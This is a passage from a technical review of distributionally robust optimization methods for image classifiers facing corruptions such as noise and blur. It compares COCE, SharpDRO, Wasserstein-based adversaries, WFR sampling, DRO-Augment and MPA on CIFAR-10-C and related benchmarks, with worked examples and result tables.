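Training lowers the loss of the third image and actively raises that of the second. The first image's loss is below the median, where the transformed loss is flat, so the image does not affect the network's parameters when η is held fixed.

The factor can never exceed 2. A mislabelled image with a loss of 7 would get a factor of 1.99, hardly more than the 1.78 of the difficult image above. This limits the damage from outliers, which Zhai and colleagues believe cause much of the instability of DRO. COCE is also no longer DRO in the strict sense, because some factors are negative and a probability distribution cannot give an image a negative weight.

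An older method called Flooding also switches between ascent and descent, but it only requires the mean loss to be near a target. With a target of 0.4, losses of 0 and 0.8 meet that requirement exactly, while COCE would still push them closer together.

### Why ascent followed by descent can reduce sharpness

SAM climbs a short distance, computes a gradient there and uses it to descend from the original point. COCE can do something similar over two ordinary steps. If the transformed loss is below the target at one step and above it at the next, the first step goes uphill and the second downhill. With both steps scaled to the same size s, and L standing for the transformed loss, the combined change in the parameters is

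−s · [∇L(θ + s∇L(θ)) − ∇L(θ)].

The difference in brackets is large where the gradient changes quickly, so the pair of steps moves the parameters towards places where the gradient is smaller. For example, with a loss of ½aθ², a single parameter θ that starts at 0.1, and s = 0.05, a curvature of a = 10 makes θ rise to 0.15 and then fall to 0.075. With a = 1, θ ends at 0.09975. The net movement is 100 times as large with the higher curvature.

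Holland and Hamada prove the general formula for steps that each use one random image, so L can refer to different images at the two steps. The proof requires the loss to cross the target from below in a single step, and the learning rate to cancel the slope of the penalty. Their experiments instead used minibatches of 100 and a preset schedule of learning rates, so the result gives a reason to expect flatter solutions but does not guarantee them.

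COCE computes one gradient per step, and SharpDRO computes two. Training on 39,950 images for 200 epochs in batches of 100 therefore takes about 80,000 gradient computations with COCE and 160,000 with SharpDRO.

### Results with the original network

Holland and Hamada used the same three datasets as Huang and colleagues, but only Gaussian noise. They trained the original Wide ResNet-28-2 on three mixtures of severity levels:

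- the original Poisson mixture, in which level 5 is rarest
- a uniform mixture, with a sixth of the images at each level
- a reversed Poisson mixture, in which 37% of the images are at level 5 and fewer than 0.5% are clean

They compared ERM, SharpDRO and two implementations of COCE, one that trains η along with the network and one that computes the median directly. Only SharpDRO had access to the severity labels. They tried six values from 0.0125 to 0.4 for SharpDRO's r and COCE's τ. They ran three trials per setting, and within each trial every method trained on the same images. The results appear only as plots.

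On the Poisson mixture, COCE ended with balanced accuracy clearly above ERM's and close to SharpDRO's on all three datasets, and the choice of τ made little difference. Holland and Hamada describe the public version of SharpDRO as "clearly very strong in practice", which partially confirms the original results. They did not rerun GroupDRO, IRM or REx, so SharpDRO's lead over those methods still has no independent support.

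Changing the mixture had only a minor effect, and the methods compared much as before. This fits poorly with the original explanation of SharpDRO, which attributes sharp solutions to the scarcity of severely corrupted images. No level is scarce in the uniform mixture, and severe images are the most common in the reversed one. If SharpDRO mainly improved accuracy on a rare level, its advantage should have shrunk. The results fit better with the idea that penalising sharpness improves this network's accuracy generally.

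### SharpDRO with a small network

Holland and Hamada then replaced the Wide ResNet with a simple network that has two convolutional layers and two hidden fully connected layers, keeping the original training settings. With the Poisson mixture, SharpDRO and both versions of COCE had lower balanced accuracy than ERM on all three datasets, and SharpDRO had by far the lowest.

The small network classifies poorly with every method. On CIFAR-100, its plotted balanced accuracies range from about 12% to 20%, while the Wide ResNet of Huang and colleagues reached 50.2% at level 5 alone with ordinary training. Holland and Hamada tested no network of intermediate size, so it is unclear at what size SharpDRO's advantage disappears.

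After ordinary training on CIFAR-100, the losses at different severity levels overlapped much more with the small network than with the large one. This suggests that the adversary cannot identify the worst level when the network is small, so the level it selects at a given step may be close to arbitrary.

Even when the losses at different levels overlap, their averages can differ reliably. Suppose the losses within each level have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the mean at level 3 is 0.2 higher than on clean images (level 0). A batch of 100 has about six level-3 images, so it will often rank the two levels wrongly. But the changes in the shares accumulate over about 400 batches per epoch. In one epoch, the share of level 3 would grow by a factor of about 2.2 relative to level 0, with a random variation of only about 14%.

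Level 5 is harder to judge because about 69% of the batches contain none of its images. Holland and Hamada write their equations for a full batch, so the equations don't show how the code handles a missing level. If the code counts the missing loss as zero, as in the earlier GroupDRO example, the error grows with the true loss. A level-5 loss of 3.5 would average about 1.1 per step, well below a clean loss of 3.0.

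Holland and Hamada also found a large gap between SharpDRO's training and test loss with the small network. They think the method may emphasise images that are too corrupted or unusual for a simple network to learn anything general from. If the adversary did settle on level 5 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, half of the training weight would fall on about 146 images.

The earlier results on large networks suggest that badly chosen weights may do more harm in a small network, which cannot fit every training image and has to trade accuracy between levels. SharpDRO might then improve at level 5 but lose balanced accuracy, or it might lose accuracy at every level. The plots of balanced accuracy and average loss cannot show which of these happens. Runs with GroupDRO and SAM on the same small network would show whether the weights or the sharpness penalty causes any drop.

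COCE's failure with the small network suggests that the same transformation does not suit networks of every size. Holland and Hamada say that using a single CVaR level, α = 0.5, is perhaps their biggest limitation. They expect the steepness of the transformation to matter a great deal, and leave open how to choose it together with the target.

### Other independent evidence

No other independent rerun of SharpDRO appears to have been published by October 2026. Kim, Lim and Song (2022) separately took up the idea of combining worst-case training with SAM in *Sharpness-aware Minimization for Worst Case Optimization*, five months before the SharpDRO paper appeared.

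Two later studies examine the DRO methods that SharpDRO builds on. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) includes GroupDRO and repeats the warning that a low training loss on a minority group does not guarantee accuracy on new examples from that group. GroupDRO also needs group labels for all training and validation examples, but some of the other methods in the study do not.

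*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports that DRO without groups sometimes did even worse than ERM, with accuracy close to zero on the worst group. GroupDRO solved part of the problem. The experiments include Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, where group differences have little in common with image noise. The results support the general point that worst-case training can reduce accuracy, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens with corrupted photographs.

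## Tests on corruptions absent from training

Under the ImageNet-C protocol, a classifier is trained only on clean images and tested on corrupted ones. An f-divergence ball around clean images contains no corrupted images, so the adversary can only give more weight to difficult clean images.

Hu, Mukherjee and Paschalidis (2025), in *DRO-Augment Framework*, trained a ResNet-18 variant on clean CIFAR-10 images. It reached 95.2% accuracy on clean test images but 24.9% under the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C. The ERM classifier of Huang and colleagues, whose training mixture included Gaussian noise at every severity level, reached 78.8% at level 5. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks and possibly different noise settings, but the 54-point gap is about nine times the 5.9 points that SharpDRO added to ERM on the same mixture. Including noisy images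 in the training data seems to matter far more than how much weight they get.

If the training data contain no corrupted images, either the adversary or the training program has to create new ones.

### The Wasserstein ball

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions P and Q measures how far probability must be moved to turn one into the other. The version used here is the square root of the smallest possible average squared distance moved. The distance between two images is usually the Euclidean distance between their pixel values, but it can also be the distance between features that a network computes from them.

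A Wasserstein ball of radius δ contains every distribution within distance δ of the training data, including those made up entirely of new images. With δ = 0.5, for example, the adversary can move every image by 0.5, or move 1% of the images by 5 and leave the rest unchanged, since √(0.01 × 25) = 0.5.

In practice, training often replaces the fixed radius with a price λ on squared distance. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, study this version, in which the worst-case loss is the average over all training images of

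maximum over z of [ℓ(θ; z, yᵢ) − λ · ‖z − xᵢ‖²].

The adversary keeps the class label fixed and searches for the image z that maximizes the loss minus a penalty for moving away from xᵢ. If the penalty weight λ is large enough, this objective has a single peak and gradient ascent finds it, but the images hardly change and the method becomes almost the same as ERM. At smaller, more useful values of λ, the objective has many local peaks, so the adversary can only approximate the worst case.

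The penalty for changing an image also limits which corruptions the adversary will use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the image by about 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5. At λ = 30, which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the penalty is about 30 × 5.5² ≈ 920. Cross-entropy practically never rises by that much, so the adversary will not add such noise. It makes much smaller changes that raise the loss as quickly as possible. Training on these may make the classifier less sensitive to pixel changes in general, and any gain on benchmark noise would have to come indirectly, through this effect.

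### Moving and reweighting together

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, analyse sets in which the adversary may do both. They measure the distance from P to Q in two stages. The adversary first reweights the training images, which gives an intermediate distribution R, and then moves the images in R to obtain Q. The optimal-transport-regularised divergence is the lowest total cost:

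minimum over R of D_f(R‖P) + C(R, Q),

where C(R, Q) is the smallest average cost of the moves. The cost of a move can be its squared distance. It can also be zero up to a fixed distance and rise beyond it, which lets the adversary go further when a particularly damaging image is just outside the limit.

The worst-case loss over all Q within total cost ρ has almost the same dual formula as an f-divergence ball:

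minimum over λ > 0 and η of λρ + η + (1/n) Σ λf*((ℓ̃ᵢ − η)/λ).

The only change is that ℓ̃ᵢ replaces the loss ℓᵢ. The adversary moves each image i to maximize its loss minus λ times the cost of the move, and ℓ̃ᵢ is that maximum. The adversary then weights the images by ℓ̃ᵢ, using the same rule as before.

An example with two images shows the effect. Image A has a loss of 0.2, which does not rise when the image moves. Image B has a loss of 0.4, which rises by 2 for every unit of distance the image moves. The penalty for moving an image is the squared distance, the generator is that of the KL divergence, and λ = 1.

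The adversary does not move A. It moves B by the distance d that maximizes 2d − d², which is d = 1. This raises the loss on B to 2.4, or 1.4 after subtracting the distance penalty. The KL weights are proportional to exp(0.2) for A and exp(1.4) for B, which gives 0.46 and 1.54. B then has 77% of the total weight, and the average loss is 1.89. The reweighting contributes 0.15 to the radius. The move contributes 0.77, because its penalty of 1 is multiplied by B's new share of the weight. The total, 0.92, is the radius for which λ = 1 is the optimal multiplier.

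Given the same budget of 0.92, weaker adversaries achieve less:

| The adversary may | Weights of A and B | Distance B moves | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Only reweight | 0 and 2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Only move | 1 and 1 | 1.36 | 1.66 |
| Do both | 0.46 and 1.54 | 1 | 1.89 |

Reweighting alone cannot raise the average above B's original loss of 0.4. Combined with moving, it adds 0.23 to the worst case because it concentrates training on the image that moving damages most. But if B is mislabelled, the combined adversary still gives it more weight, just as an f-divergence ball would.

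Smoothed f-divergences are a related family that also combines movement with reweighting. According to Birrell and Shen, the existing guarantee for this family is that, with high probability, the worst-case loss on the training sample is at least as large as the true loss. For their own sets, they prove that the lowest achievable worst-case loss on the sample approaches its true value as the sample grows.

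In the version where the adversary only moves images, with losses between 0 and 1 and 50,000 training images, the chance that the sample value is too low by more than 0.01 plus a term for the model's complexity is below one in 20,000. That term may be large for a deep network, and the result does not show whether blur or noise lies inside the uncertainty set.

### Weights that stay within one image

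Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao (WFR) flows also combine movement with changes in weight, and the name suggests another combined uncertainty set. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use them for something else. Their uncertainty is a Wasserstein penalty with an added entropy term, which makes the adversary spread each image over a cloud of altered versions instead of moving it to a single point. The WFR flow is a way of drawing samples from that cloud:

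1. Make several copies of one training image, with equal weights.
2. Move each copy towards higher loss, minus the cost of moving, and add some random noise.
3. Raise the weights of copies that do well on this measure and lower the others, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
4. If a copy's weight falls below a threshold, restart it at the position of another copy and let the two share their weight equally.
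5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then train on the weighted average loss of the copies.

Step 3 rescales the weights of each photograph's copies separately, so every photograph counts equally in training. For example, a photograph whose copies have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 counts as much as one whose copies have weights of 0.5 and 0.5. WFR results therefore do not show what happens when an adversary favours difficult photographs over easy ones.

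Xu and Zhu also describe a set that would allow this. It replaces each training image with a distribution over nearby images and penalises KL divergence from the resulting smooth distribution. With squared distance as the cost, the nearby images are the original plus Gaussian noise, so the support includes noisy images and the adversary can favour both the worst noise patterns and the worst photographs. Xu and Zhu point out that sampling from this worst case requires a weight for each photograph that is intractable to compute exactly.

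### A gradient penalty on top of data augmentation

DRO-Augment, the simplest of the methods tested on CIFAR-10-C, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss instead of moving images during training. If an adversary moves an image by a small distance δ, the loss rises by at most about δ times the length of its gradient with respect to the pixels. With a gradient of length 3 and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.3. The penalty is the average of the bound over the images. It resembles the penalty in SharpDRO, which concerns changes in the network's parameters instead of the pixels.

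The theory behind this approximation assumes that the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For 50,000 images, 1/√n is about 0.004, whereas the Gaussian noise in the earlier example moves an image by 5.5. The approximation therefore gives no guarantee for corruptions of that size.

DRO-Augment applies the penalty to images that the training program has already altered by data augmentation. Hu, Mukherjee and Paschalidis tried three kinds. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. AugMix combines several altered versions of an image, for example with shifts or changes in contrast. NoisyMix blends images at the level of the network's features, injects noise and trains the network to give stable predictions. They trained each version for 200 epochs and tested it on all 15 corruption types at all five severity levels. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, without and with the DRO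 penalty:

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 / – | 47.9 / 49.2 |
| Mixup | 79.7 / 81.2 | 52.6 / 54.1 |
| AugMix | 87.1 / 88.2 | 61.3 / 62.8 |
| NoisyMix | 91.2 / 91.7 | 71.0 / 71.6 |

The DRO penalty raises accuracy in every comparison, but by at most 1.5 points. Augmentation alone adds 5 to 17 points on CIFAR-10-C and 5 to 23 on CIFAR-100-C. The penalty helps least with NoisyMix, the strongest augmentation. In an ablation on CIFAR-100-C, a loss that rewards consistent predictions across altered versions of an image raised accuracy by 2.6 points over augmentation alone, compared with 1.6 for the penalty.

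Hu, Mukherjee and Paschalidis do not report how much these results vary between training runs, so it is hard to tell how much a half-point difference means. All the averages moved in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The penalty's effect also varied widely between corruption types, with the largest gains generally for noise and blur. At severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C, it raised Mixup's accuracy on impulse noise from 21.0% to 31.4%, but lowered it on reduced contrast from 65.1% to 61.2%. On CIFAR-100-C, however, it lowered Mixup's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 11.7% to 10.0%.

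Part of the advantage of augmentation may come from overlap between the training augmentations and the test corruptions. NoisyMix uses noise in training, and three of the 15 test corruptions are types of noise. It raised average accuracy on impulse noise from 56.6% to 95.1%. But overlap cannot explain all of the advantage, because NoisyMix also raised accuracy under the strongest defocus blur on CIFAR-100-C from 32.6% to 71.6%, and its description does not list blur as part of the method.

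These experiments also showed that the same severity level reduces accuracy much more for some corruptions than for others. Without augmentation, accuracy at level 5 on CIFAR-10-C ranged from 24.9% for Gaussian noise to 91.3% for brightness. Hu, Mukherjee and Paschalidis therefore propose a revised benchmark in which each level causes a similar loss of accuracy for every corruption type. On the revised CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-18's accuracy falls from about 86% at level 1 to 52% at level 5. Basing difficulty on ResNets makes the levels easier to compare, but different corruptions may be hard for another kind of network. The published results on the revised benchmark cover four ResNets and do not include DRO-Augment.

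### Stronger adversaries in pixel space

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues instead let the adversary produce new images during training. They started from a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and trained it for another 50 with each method. Their simplest adversary, particle ascent (PA), starts at each training image and follows the gradient uphill, independently of the other images.

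This independence can waste distance, which an optimal adversary never does. In a two-dimensional example, PA moves the point (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and the point (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00). The squared distances add up to 36.6. Swapping the two destinations would give the same pair of new points with a total of only 28.0.

The study proposes two remedies. Multi-start particle ascent (MPA) lets every image in a batch switch to the position of another moved image if that gives it a higher loss after paying for the distance. ICNN-DRO trains a second network to move all the images. Its design guarantees that no exchange of destinations could save distance. The table compares both with ERM and five other methods, in per cent:

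| Method | How it changes training images | Clean | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Average, levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No adversarial change | 93.1 | 91.5 | 83.8 | 68.4 | 81.9 |
| PA | Separate ascent for each image | 90.1 | 87.1 | 80.2 | 69.7 | 79.2 |
| RO | Separate ascent, at most 0.5 from the original | 90.1 | 87.2 | 81.8 | 70.1 | 79.9 |
| SDRO | Random cloud around each image | 90.0 | 87.1 | 80.3 | 70.1 | 79.4 |
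| WFR | Weighted random cloud around each image | 91.0 | 88.6 | 82.9 | 71.1 | 81.1 |
| NN-DRO | Unrestricted second network | 89.5 | 85.9 | 78.6 | 67.4 | 77.3 |
| MPA | Ascent with switching between images | 91.4 | 89.3 | 84.5 | 74.5 | 83.2 |
| ICNN-DRO | Restricted second network | 91.4 | 89.2 | 84.0 | 74.0 | 82.8 |

Only MPA and ICNN-DRO beat ERM on average, by 1.3 and 0.9 points. The other five methods do worse than ERM on average, although four of them beat it at severity level 5. MPA helps mainly on severe corruption. It beats ERM by 6.1 points at level 5 but trails it by 2.2 points at level 1.

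Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often severe corruption occurs. If clean images and the five corruption levels occur in the proportions of the Poisson mixture, overall accuracy is 90.7% for ERM and 89.2% for MPA. If most images are as corrupted as level 5, MPA is clearly better.

ICNN-DRO's accuracy on clean images is 1.7 points below that of ERM, although Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues write that the method improves resilience to corruption without sacrificing accuracy on ordinary images. It also does worse than ERM on two sets of newly collected photographs without artificial corruption, scoring 82.6% against 87.1% on CIFAR-10.1 and 80.1% against 83.1% on CIFAR-10.2.

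The reason for MPA's success is also uncertain. If two photographs differ by 0.2 in a typical pixel value, their squared distance is about 123, so at λ = 30 the penalty for switching from one to the other is about 3,700. Unless the program scales the distance differently, MPA should therefore almost never switch photographs. MPA also takes 30 ascent steps per image, while PA takes 20, and the two use different rules for the step size. These differences may account for some or all of MPA's four-point lead over PA. Running MPA with only the switching turned off would show how much of the lead comes from switching.

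The comparison between WFR and SDRO has a similar weakness. Both approximate the same entropy-regularised problem, and WFR is 1.7 points better on average. But WFR used 32 copies per image and SDRO only 8, so the lead can't be attributed solely to how WFR weights the copies. The corruption results also have no error bars.

Accuracies from this study and from DRO-Augment are not directly comparable. Ordinary training reached 81.9% on CIFAR-10-C in one study and 74.4% in the other, though both used a type of ResNet-18. This 7.5-point difference is larger than any average gain from DRO in either study.

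### Adversarial attacks are a different test

Most research on perturbing images focuses on adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image to fool a classifier. These changes resemble the ones the adversary makes during training, so the gains over ERM are much larger than on common corruptions. When AutoAttack, a standard collection of such attacks, could perturb each CIFAR-10 test image by at most 0.5, accuracy was 0.2% for ERM, 48.9% for PA, 54.5% for MPA and 57.7% for ICNN-DRO. PA was almost 49 points more accurate than ERM under attack but 2.7 points less accurate on common corruptions.

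In the DRO-Augment ablation, adding a mixing step to augmentation with the consistency loss raised accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-100-C from 63.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, from 36.3% to 17.9%. The datasets differ, but the result is another reason not to treat success against attacks as evidence of robustness to blur or noise.

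Most of the available evidence on reweighting comes from attacks. Xu and Zhu compared their WFR sampler with a version that moves the copies of each photograph the same way but keeps their weights fixed. On CIFAR-10, changing the weights lowered the error under the strongest attack limited by Euclidean distance from 27.7% to 26.7%, and the error on clean images from 12.1% to 11.1%. Each difference is about as large as the variation between runs, and the weights only distinguish between copies of the same photograph.

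Birrell and Shen cite earlier experiments in which adding an f-divergence to several established adversarial training methods, so that the program also reweights the altered images, further improved robustness to attacks. Neither DRO-Augment nor the study by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues includes such a term, so their results on common corruptions do not show whether it would help there too. A direct test would train three models on clean images, one by altering the images, one by reweighting them and one by doing both, all with the same λ, and compare them on CIFAR-10-C. Duchi and Namkoong's digit experiment suggests that reweighting alone would have a small effect, since reweighting barely changed the error on typewritten digits when the training data contained none.

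### Weighting generated copies

A training program can also put corrupted images into the support by generating them. If it makes a corrupted copy of every clean image at each of the five severity levels, each level, including the clean one, has a 1/6 share of the data. To put all the weight on level 5, the adversary then needs a KL radius of log 6 ≈ 1.8, or a radius of 2.5 with the halved chi-squared generator, compared with 5.8 and 166 in the Poisson mixture. A random batch of 128 would contain about 21 images at level 5, whereas most batches from the Poisson mixture contain none. The program can also record the severity level of each copy as it generates it, so no separate labeling is needed and the adversary can weight whole levels, as in GroupDRO.

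This approach is limited by the choice of corruptions to generate. If the program generates only uniform noise, which the benchmark's rules allow, the weights can shift training towards the strongest noise but cannot add snow or fog. Too much weight on one generated corruption might also reduce accuracy on others, as DRO-Augment's penalty reduced Mixup's accuracy on images with reduced contrast. A fair test would compare worst-case weights with equal weights on the same generated copies, and measure the difference separately for corruptions that do and do not resemble the generated ones.
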